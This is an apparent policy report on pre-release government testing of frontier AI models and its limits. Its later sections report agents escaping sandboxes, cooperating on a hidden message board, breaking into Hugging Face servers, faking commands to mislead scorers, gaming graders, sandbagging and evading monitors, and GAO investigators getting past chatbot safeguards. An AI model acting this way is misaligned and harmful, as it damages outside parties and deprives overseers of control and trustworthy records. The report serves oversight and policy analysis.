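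The Act does not specify what a good evaluation looks like or how a company should document it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies those details. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find another way to show that it meets them.

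Signatories promise the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each new model. In it the developer describes the model, sets out the risks it examined and the safeguards it added, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber attack;
- loss of human control over the model;
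- harmful manipulation of people.

This is much broader than the American order of June 2026, which set a threshold for cyber capabilities alone. The developer does most of the testing but must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The public gets at most a summary.

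The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report straight away. For a model launched on 17 November 2026, the latest deadline would be 8 December.

A limited preview can affect when the report is due. EU law counts the first commercial supply of a product in the EU as placing it on the market, even when the product is free. A preview that included a few European companies would therefore probably make the report due when the preview started, but one confined to American companies, as the first stage of GPT-5.6 mostly seems to have been, would not.

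### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require access to the model for an evaluation, including to its source code. It may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

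The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. A company that refuses, or denies the evaluators access, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These formal powers are stronger than those of any American testing body, but they do not require a preview with prior approval. Unlike a licensing system, the AI Act lets a developer that has done its assessment launch on the day it sends its report, without waiting for anyone in Brussels to read it.

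The Commission could try to step in before release. It may know about a model months before launch, and under its guidelines a developer's duty to manage systemic risks starts with the main training run. But the law sets no date by which officials must have access to the finished model. A formal evaluation also takes time, because the AI Office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission is most likely to use these powers against a model that Europeans are already using.

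The European system is more predictable than the American export controls on Fable 5, because the Commission would have to act under published criteria and the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

### China: assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies. Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers chatbots open to the public.

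The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It then applies to the regulator's provincial office with its assessment report, information about its training data, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial and national officials review the application and try out the service.

In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical standard that shows what the assessment measures. The document, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, support for separatism, or material that harms the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringements of people's rights, and answers too unreliable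 for sensitive uses such as medicine.

To meet the standard, the company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

The standard also requires a set of questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, and building one that does is harder than building a keyword filter.

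Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that the company failed the first time for no clear reason and that the whole process took months.

A company may not lawfully open the service to the public until the filing is complete, so the regulator can block a launch. The regulator can also order a service to suspend operations after launch. It publishes the names of services that have completed the filing (346 by the end of March 2025) but not their test results.

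The Chinese assessment barely covers the dangers that most worry American and British testers. The 2024 standard lists long-term risks for companies to watch for, including the use of models to write malware or make biological weapons, but its pass marks concern content and training data. A model could be excellent at breaking into networks and still pass, so long as it gave acceptable answers. In the terms used for Western tests, the assessment mainly tests the safeguards in the version customers will use, with a much longer list of forbidden subjects.

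The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt. They don't clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download. A strong open model could therefore be available worldwide before any chatbot filed with Chinese regulators uses it.

### The three systems compared

| Question | Britain | European Union | China |
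|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | The AI Act is; the Code of Practice is not | Yes, for services open to the mainland public |
| What does the developer hand over? | Access to the model, on agreed terms | Notification, and documents on request; signatories also send a safety report | Assessment report, training data details, blocked keywords, test questions |
| When? | Before release, if the developer agrees | Notification within two weeks of the threshold; report by market placement, or up to 15 business days later | Before public launch |
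| Who tests? | UK AISI | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | The developer or a contractor, then officials |
| What do they look for? | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities, weak safeguards, unauthorised action | Weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, manipulation | Political and other forbidden content, discrimination, unlawful training data |
| What is published? | Results the institute selects | Summaries at most | Names of filed services |
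| Can the authority block release? | No | It needn't approve a release, but can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |

### Who tests first?

The US and British governments came into conflict because both want to run the same American models before launch. The European Union mostly accepts a report on launch day, and China's filing rules affect only companies that offer a service there.

Trump's June order seems to put US government testing first, since its period of up to 30 days comes before "other trusted partners" get access. If American officials count the British institute among those partners, the September request applied the same sequence to an ally.

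Testing in one country after the other delays release. If the Americans take their full 30 days and the British then need another two weeks, the developer waits 44 days before its first customers get the model, against 30 if both governments start together. The developer will be tempted to cut the second test short. Four days were apparently enough for the British cyber tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, but the search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took several rounds of attack and repair, which would not have fit into the last week before launch.

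The American official argued for going first on the grounds that US systems should be secure before partners see a model. This is less persuasive because British testers are a small group in an allied government, so sharing a model with them is not like releasing it. Washington could have made the stronger argument that each additional tester adds some risk, since in July agents in one of UK AISI's own tests had acted against real people and organisations. But American companies have had similar accidents in their own tests, so this risk is more a reason for better security everywhere than for putting the British second.

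The team that tests second sees a model closer to the version customers will get, and it can check the first team's fixes. But if it finds a serious new problem, the developer has little time left to respond. The US and British institutes avoided this in 2024 by testing in parallel. The public would also learn less if the British tests came too late or not at all, because American agencies publish so little.

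More governments will probably want to preview models before release. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Australia's AI safety institute agreed in May to share research findings with Britain's. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security in June, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul to work on common methods. Sharing findings is much easier than giving every country its own preview, but it works badly for classified results, which may be the ones an ally most needs.

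For now, the developer's home government has most of the power over the order. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the restored access would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Once a model's weights are public, any government can test it without asking the developer or another government, but attackers can start using it on the same day. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

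## What happened when other fields reviewed sensitive work before release?

From 1981, American cryptographers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency rarely asked for changes. In 2011 a biosecurity board advised the US government to keep parts of two influenza papers secret, then changed its mind, and journals published both. Aviation has the strictest system of the three, because an airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX had that approval, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

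### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

For decades the NSA had little competition in designing and breaking codes. That changed in the 1970s, when businesses began sending sensitive data by computer and university researchers published new encryption methods. Wallerstein (1982) explained in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency worried foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn from a paper that their existing codes were weak. It also worried that research might expose weaknesses in American codes, which the government could not replace quickly. Some government equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

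George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. The following April he received a secrecy order under a 1951 law. If he disclosed how the device worked to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Like Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic 48 years later, the order gave no reason and no end date. It also didn't mention an appeal, although the law allowed one.

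The order required Davida to report the names of people who had received his technical report, but he could hardly comply. His department's secretary might already have sent it to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant application.

The government lifted the order in June 1978, after protests and national press coverage. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, wrote that the patent's owners had not used the formal remedies and credited the university's administration with the reversal. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told Congress that a mid-level employee had been able to impose the order, in a well-meaning attempt to maintain a limit that researchers had already passed. An inventor without a supportive university and press coverage might have waited much longer than the two months it took this professor to get the decision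 reversed.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Inman said in a public speech that he was concerned the government had "too little" power over private research, while some people thought it had too much, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. The NSA proposed a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptography research without a licence.

The NSA's legal position was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department had concluded in an internal memorandum that using arms export rules to block private cryptography publications was unconstitutional (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The memorandum was not binding, and the Bernstein cases did not test the question in court until the 1990s, but it gave the agency a good reason to seek voluntary cooperation.

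The American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't tell how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they had not seen the NSA's evidence.

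In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would return it promptly, explaining any proposed changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. Neither authors nor publishers would have to accept the result.

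The appeal committee was a useful idea because the agency that wanted a change would not have chosen most of the people judging its request. But the committee could not compel anyone either, so it was useful only as a second opinion for both sides.

Davida, also a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and that a voluntary system could become the first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought foreign spying on private companies was the greater danger. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* quoted him calling the NSA's efforts at control "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful".

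His argument about companies has held up, because they needed strong encryption for the same reason the government did. Wallerstein described the government's fears at length, but he also acknowledged that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving business data exposed. His paper was an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences review. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), that review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country's security.

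Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true for papers. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with everyone involved. Landau put the total at 35 by that year and said the NSA had requested changes in two. By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The NSA would no longer give exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish because of an NSA request.

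The early figures make it hard to accept Pierce's judgment that the system was a failure. Pierce cited a book that called it "all but officially ignored", but the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even 35 submissions by the end of 1982 would have been at least one paper in six. The total of 500 suggests that participation grew.

Pierce had better evidence of harm to research, including the case of a scientist who turned down a government grant because he feared NSA control of his work. That fear seems to have faded. USACM (1994), a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, found that the two-year trial was still running and had caused no long-term chilling effect.

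Despite these results, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, particularly since a journal was reviewing each paper at the same time. The worry was reasonable, because a voluntary system with an excellent record can still miss an author who doesn't send a paper in. Outsiders also can't tell whether the two early changes protected anything important.

Government funding made some of this less voluntary. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the academic research, and the NSA reviewed applications for NSF grants. When the NSF funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in December 1980, it required him to hold back any results that might need classification while officials reviewed them. If the review took more than 60 days, he no longer had to wait. The American order of June 2026 also limits how long the government has access, but a limit that ends the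 author's duty to wait gives officials a stronger reason to be quick.

A later mistake showed how much the choice of reviewer mattered. In July 1986, three Israeli scientists applied for an American patent on a way to prove identity without revealing a secret code. The US Army asked for a secrecy order, which arrived in January 1987, after the scientists had presented the work at conferences. According to Landau, computer scientists and a reporter called the NSA, which apparently intervened, and the government rescinded the order within two days of the calls. NSA specialists knew that the work was public and that the scientists were foreign, but the Army's reviewers did not. Landau still thought several agencies should review patents, because the NSA might make the next mistake.

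Wallerstein cautioned against copying the system in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few papers caused problems, and the NSA understood the subject because it used codes itself. Frontier AI also has few developers, and the NSA has expertise here too, at least on hacking. But most cryptography papers are likely to be harmless, whereas every new frontier model may be better at hacking than the last. Removing a model's hacking ability is also harder than deleting a dangerous paragraph from a paper, because the same knowledge helps the model repair software.

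Delay also does more harm in AI, because a company loses sales while a finished model waits for release. A cryptographer lost little while the NSA read a paper, since a journal was going to spend months reviewing it anyway.

### The two H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

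The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not order this, but the journals and authors held the papers back while governments discussed what to do.

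The review came too late to keep everything secret. The experiments were finished, and Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in Malta that September.

The larger difficulty was deciding who should get the missing details. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to watch for, and vaccine researchers could use the information. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured eventually publishing the research in full, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the details only to approved people.

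The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further changes. The board now thought the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to cause harm, and that the information could help with monitoring the virus. Fouchier had also clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air.

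Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. The board's change of view is easier to defend for Kawaoka's paper than for Fouchier's, since a third of the voters still opposed publishing Fouchier's.

The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's paper and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after the board's first advice.

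The failure to find a way to share the details is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A scientist who receives a method can pass it on to anyone, whereas a company that hosts its model can limit access to vetted customers and later withdraw that access. But a developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as the two journals.

The case also suggests that officials should start reviewing work earlier. While the board was meeting in March, the US government issued a policy directing funding agencies to look for dangerous research among their current and proposed projects. An AI preview just before launch would also come late, because the developer has already trained the model and its employees may already be using it.

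### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner can't enter commercial service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. They act on the FAA's behalf but remain on the company's payroll.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

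The FAA had first assessed a weaker version of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to separate groups, making the software's full effect hard to recognise.

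Boeing had also known of a warning sign since 2012. The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a simulator test that year in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

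Delegation explains only part of the failure. American airlines had very few passenger deaths under much the same system in the decade before the crashes, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know an aircraft better than anyone in government. A fully independent inspector could also have missed the danger if Boeing had described the old version of MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

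The FAA also hesitated after the first crash. In a December 2018 analysis, it estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had acted. The MAX stayed out of American passenger service for more than 20 months.

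Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

The main difference between aviation and AI is that aviation regulators have detailed standards to compare a product with. The FAA has written requirements built up over decades of accident investigations, and it can ask how often a part should be allowed to fail. An AI tester can measure how often a model completes an attack on a simulated network, but there is no agreed standard for how often is too often. Airlines also want their aircraft to be safe, while some of a model's users will deliberately look for ways to do harm with it.

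### Which lessons apply to AI models?

| Question | Cryptography papers | H5N1 papers | 737 MAX | American AI previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was review voluntary? | Yes, though funding gave officials some influence | The advice was not binding, but the NIH had paid for the work | No | Formally, with strong pressure to take part |
| What stayed secret? | The NSA's evidence and most details of its requests | The methods, for several months | Boeing's test data and changes to MCAS | The benchmark, the framework and most results |
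| Were the reviewers independent and expert? | Expert, but the NSA had its own interest in secrecy | Outside experts, who relied partly on the authors' explanations | FAA staff relied on Boeing employees | Government experts, who rely on developers for access |
| Could anyone recall the product? | No | No | Yes | Yes for hosted models, no for published weights |

The clearest lesson from the 737 MAX is that approval covers only what the reviewers saw. This applies almost directly to AI, because developers keep training models and changing safeguards during testing. Developers should have to tell testers about any important change and let them repeat the affected tests. UK AISI did not get to verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5, a check that someone deciding whether to release the model would have wanted.

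Developers will do much of the testing in any review system, because they have more staff and computing power than a government institute. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to give government testers the developer's raw results, including failures, and to let them choose some tests themselves, but it is not a good reason to exclude the developer's engineers.

The cryptography plan's deadline, explanation and appeal committee would also work for AI, since none of them depends on the product being a paper. OpenAI and Anthropic might have found it easier to accept official requests in June 2026 if an outside panel could have reviewed the evidence in confidence. The panel's members would need security clearances, because without them they would have the same trouble as the Study Group in judging what had to stay secret.

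The NSA's practice of rarely objecting to papers is harder to copy. Few papers threatened its work, so it could leave nearly all of them alone, and authors kept submitting them partly for that reason. If officials find something worrying in most frontier models, developers will have less reason to submit them voluntarily. Proposals for mandatory testing are meant to solve that problem, but a mandate alone would not provide the written standards that make aircraft certification workable.

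A review has to catch less before release if the developer can withdraw the model afterward. A company can switch off a hosted model faster than an airline can ground a fleet, so officials can tolerate more uncertainty at launch if somebody watches for problems and is willing to act on them. After the first MAX crash, the FAA had the power to ground the plane and an estimate of what might happen if nobody fixed it, but it didn't ground the plane until after the second crash.

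## What can a test before release miss?

A well-run test can miss a danger that appears only when a model has more time, runs with different software or faces many more people trying to misuse it. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent harm inside the developer's own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

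### Too little time or effort

The token budget testers give a model affects what they find, as UK AISI saw when it lifted its cap for GPT-5.5. The Hugging Face case suggests that a larger budget can also change how a model behaves. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can get. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox (the isolated computer that was supposed to contain it) and join an unauthorised message board. A tester who gave an agent a small token budget might have seen it only fail at a hard task.

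The choice of tasks also affected how much bad behaviour the test revealed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks normally improves a test of skill, but here it would have hidden most of the bad behaviour. Customers also set impossible tasks, usually by accident.

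Scoring mistakes can make a model look better than it is. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answer to any task without attacking the target. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so this cheat would have passed.

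### A different version or different tools

Government testers may examine a model without the software and instructions that customers will get with it. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computers outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but companies that build a model into their own products write their own instructions and may lose some of that protection.

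The model can also change after it is tested. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's test on a simulated corporate network twice as often as the first version.

Agents at OpenAI without internet access could install software through Artifactory, an ordinary package store that the company ran internally. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. A test of the same models without the package store would have missed both. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) makes the general claim in a set of slides that AI behaviour is "not fully determined before deployment" and keeps changing as a system is used with real users, data and tools.

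Testers also tend to run agents one at a time. Wijk and colleagues report that agents working together at OpenAI reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Ten separate attempts on a cyber range are therefore weak evidence of what ten cooperating agents could do there.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

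A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI disclosed at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model could sandbag undetected by its monitors and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI had pushed Astra to do these things, so the results show that it can do them but not that it usually would. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's other tests, but it was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Each such change gives testers less evidence when they rely on that reasoning to catch a model holding back.

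The ExploitGym agents knew they were being tested and spent days trying to fool the scorer. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command. All of this was on a small scale. The figure is approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, for much of the reading.

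OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings could be right if the logs accurately recorded a decoy command. Either way, human testers need records that the model cannot influence.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recounts that Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, although the test machines were connected to the live internet. The targets suffer the same harm either way, but bad behaviour in those conditions is harder to interpret, because the model might have acted differently had it known that the targets were real.

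### What a large number of users can find

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, testers attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If they spent 3,000 hours and had the same chance of success in each, finding none would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 customers trying for an hour each would succeed about 100 times.

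Most customers are less skilled than professional testers, and developers block methods as they discover them, so the real number could be much lower. But users have months to try and can copy one another's methods. Within two days of Fable's launch, Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards, though not a universal one.

### GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tried something similar in spring 2026. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, and published the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026).

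GAO randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm, according to MeriTalk (2026). Safeguards intervened on all four, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable attack plans from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish the prompts or the techniques.

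The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. However, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that one proposed date matched no scheduled event, and that other answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

GAO accepted several limits on its findings:

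- The tests captured one point in time, and the companies have since changed their products.
- There were too few trials for statistical significance.
- The platforms faced different scenarios, so nobody can rank them from the results.
- GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and did not test every instruction.

Anthropic raised the most important objection, that GAO had no baseline. Without knowing what the same investigators could have found in 12 hours with a search engine, nobody can tell how much the AI helped them. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. Yet it claimed in its summary, without having made that comparison, that the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently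 separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had drawn on outside sources and experience to assemble the plans.

The evidence about safeguards is much stronger than the evidence about added danger. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported one company's breakdown of more than 300 prompts, in which a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected to something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and apparently found that three, or under 1 percent, fell short of its policies. Even a safeguard that rarely fails can be inadequate against someone who needs only a few useful answers and has time to keep trying.

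### Why GAO's results don't measure previews

GAO tested four products that customers were already using, and it has not disclosed which versions had gone through a government test before release. Even if all four had, a weakness found afterwards would not show that the earlier testers missed it, because they might have reported it and the developer might have released the model anyway. UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 when OpenAI released it.

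The scenarios also differed from what previews mostly cover. Trump's June order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities, but an explosive device or a physical attack on a substation requires no hacking. A preview could measure a model's cyber skills perfectly without testing for either scenario.

GAO's work is still relevant to previews because GAO tested the complete product, including the filters and account checks that a test of the model alone leaves out. GAO also used common techniques, which any government safeguard test should try. To measure how much previews miss, officials would have to run the same tests on the same model before and after release, and record what they told the developer in between.

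### The attack on Hugging Face

Testing itself caused the harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber filters to measure what its models could do, as testers normally must. By 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks had rebuilt their message board and found a new way onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their tasks, found login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed, and combined these with unknown flaws in its systems.

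Between 11 and 13 July, without any human telling them to attack anyone, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first said they were searching for test solutions.

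An internal research model carried out most of the attack. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. One repeated another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and a second copied some private data into a public dataset. These Sol agents ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the version customers use.

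The dates overlap closely with those of GPT-5.6's release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's agents | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving notes on 12 May and reach the internet by 26 May | OpenAI starts previewing it to the government late in the month |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | About 20 companies get access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after an outage | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch |
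| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | Broad release on 9 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Already on general sale |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role | Already on general sale |

Officials cleared GPT-5.6 before the attack, so testing during the 13-day preview could not have uncovered it. But several warning signs appeared while the government was reviewing the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some and failed to act on others.

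An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If those leaders didn't know, government officials probably didn't either.

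The attack is weak evidence that officials were wrong to let customers use GPT-5.6. OpenAI says its normal filters would have flagged the dangerous work, and Sol played the smaller part in the attack. The attack apparently did not deter federal agencies. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that GPT-5.6 was available for government work.

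The internal model is the bigger problem for previews. OpenAI never planned to give it to trusted partners, so the June order's 30-day period would never have started. A preview timed to release cannot prevent harm from a model that is still in training or used only by employees.

There were other cases besides Hugging Face. TechRadar's columnist wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He put the true number at more than 80, though that is his own tally and his company sells security services. He also wrote that Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

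### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on this earlier stage. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the title does not imply that the agents are smarter than people.

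The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or security measures. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is harmed, a control incident is caused by the AI system. The definition excludes actions an agent takes after an attacker hijacks it with hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

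The ten practices fall into five stages, which National Law Review summarised:

| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and start a run only once senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, plant decoys that reveal an escape, and keep agents away from the monitoring logs |
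| Respond | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and preserve the model and its records |
| Recover | Rebuild from a clean copy and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal reporting duties, and voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA |

Some of this advice would clearly have helped OpenAI. Pausing the agents on 27 June, as the agencies suggest in their response practices, would have interrupted the agents' work inside Artifactory more than a week before the outage. The recovery advice might have helped less. OpenAI blocked the known routes before it resumed evaluations on 7 July, but the agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw. Replaying the earlier incident would only have confirmed that the known routes were blocked. The agencies seem to have anticipated this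 problem, because they also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

The reporting practice could also make previews better informed. If OpenAI had reported the May episode to CAISI, officials could have asked about it while reviewing GPT-5.6. But a company can report a serious episode only if it recognises it as serious, and sharing near-misses remains voluntary.

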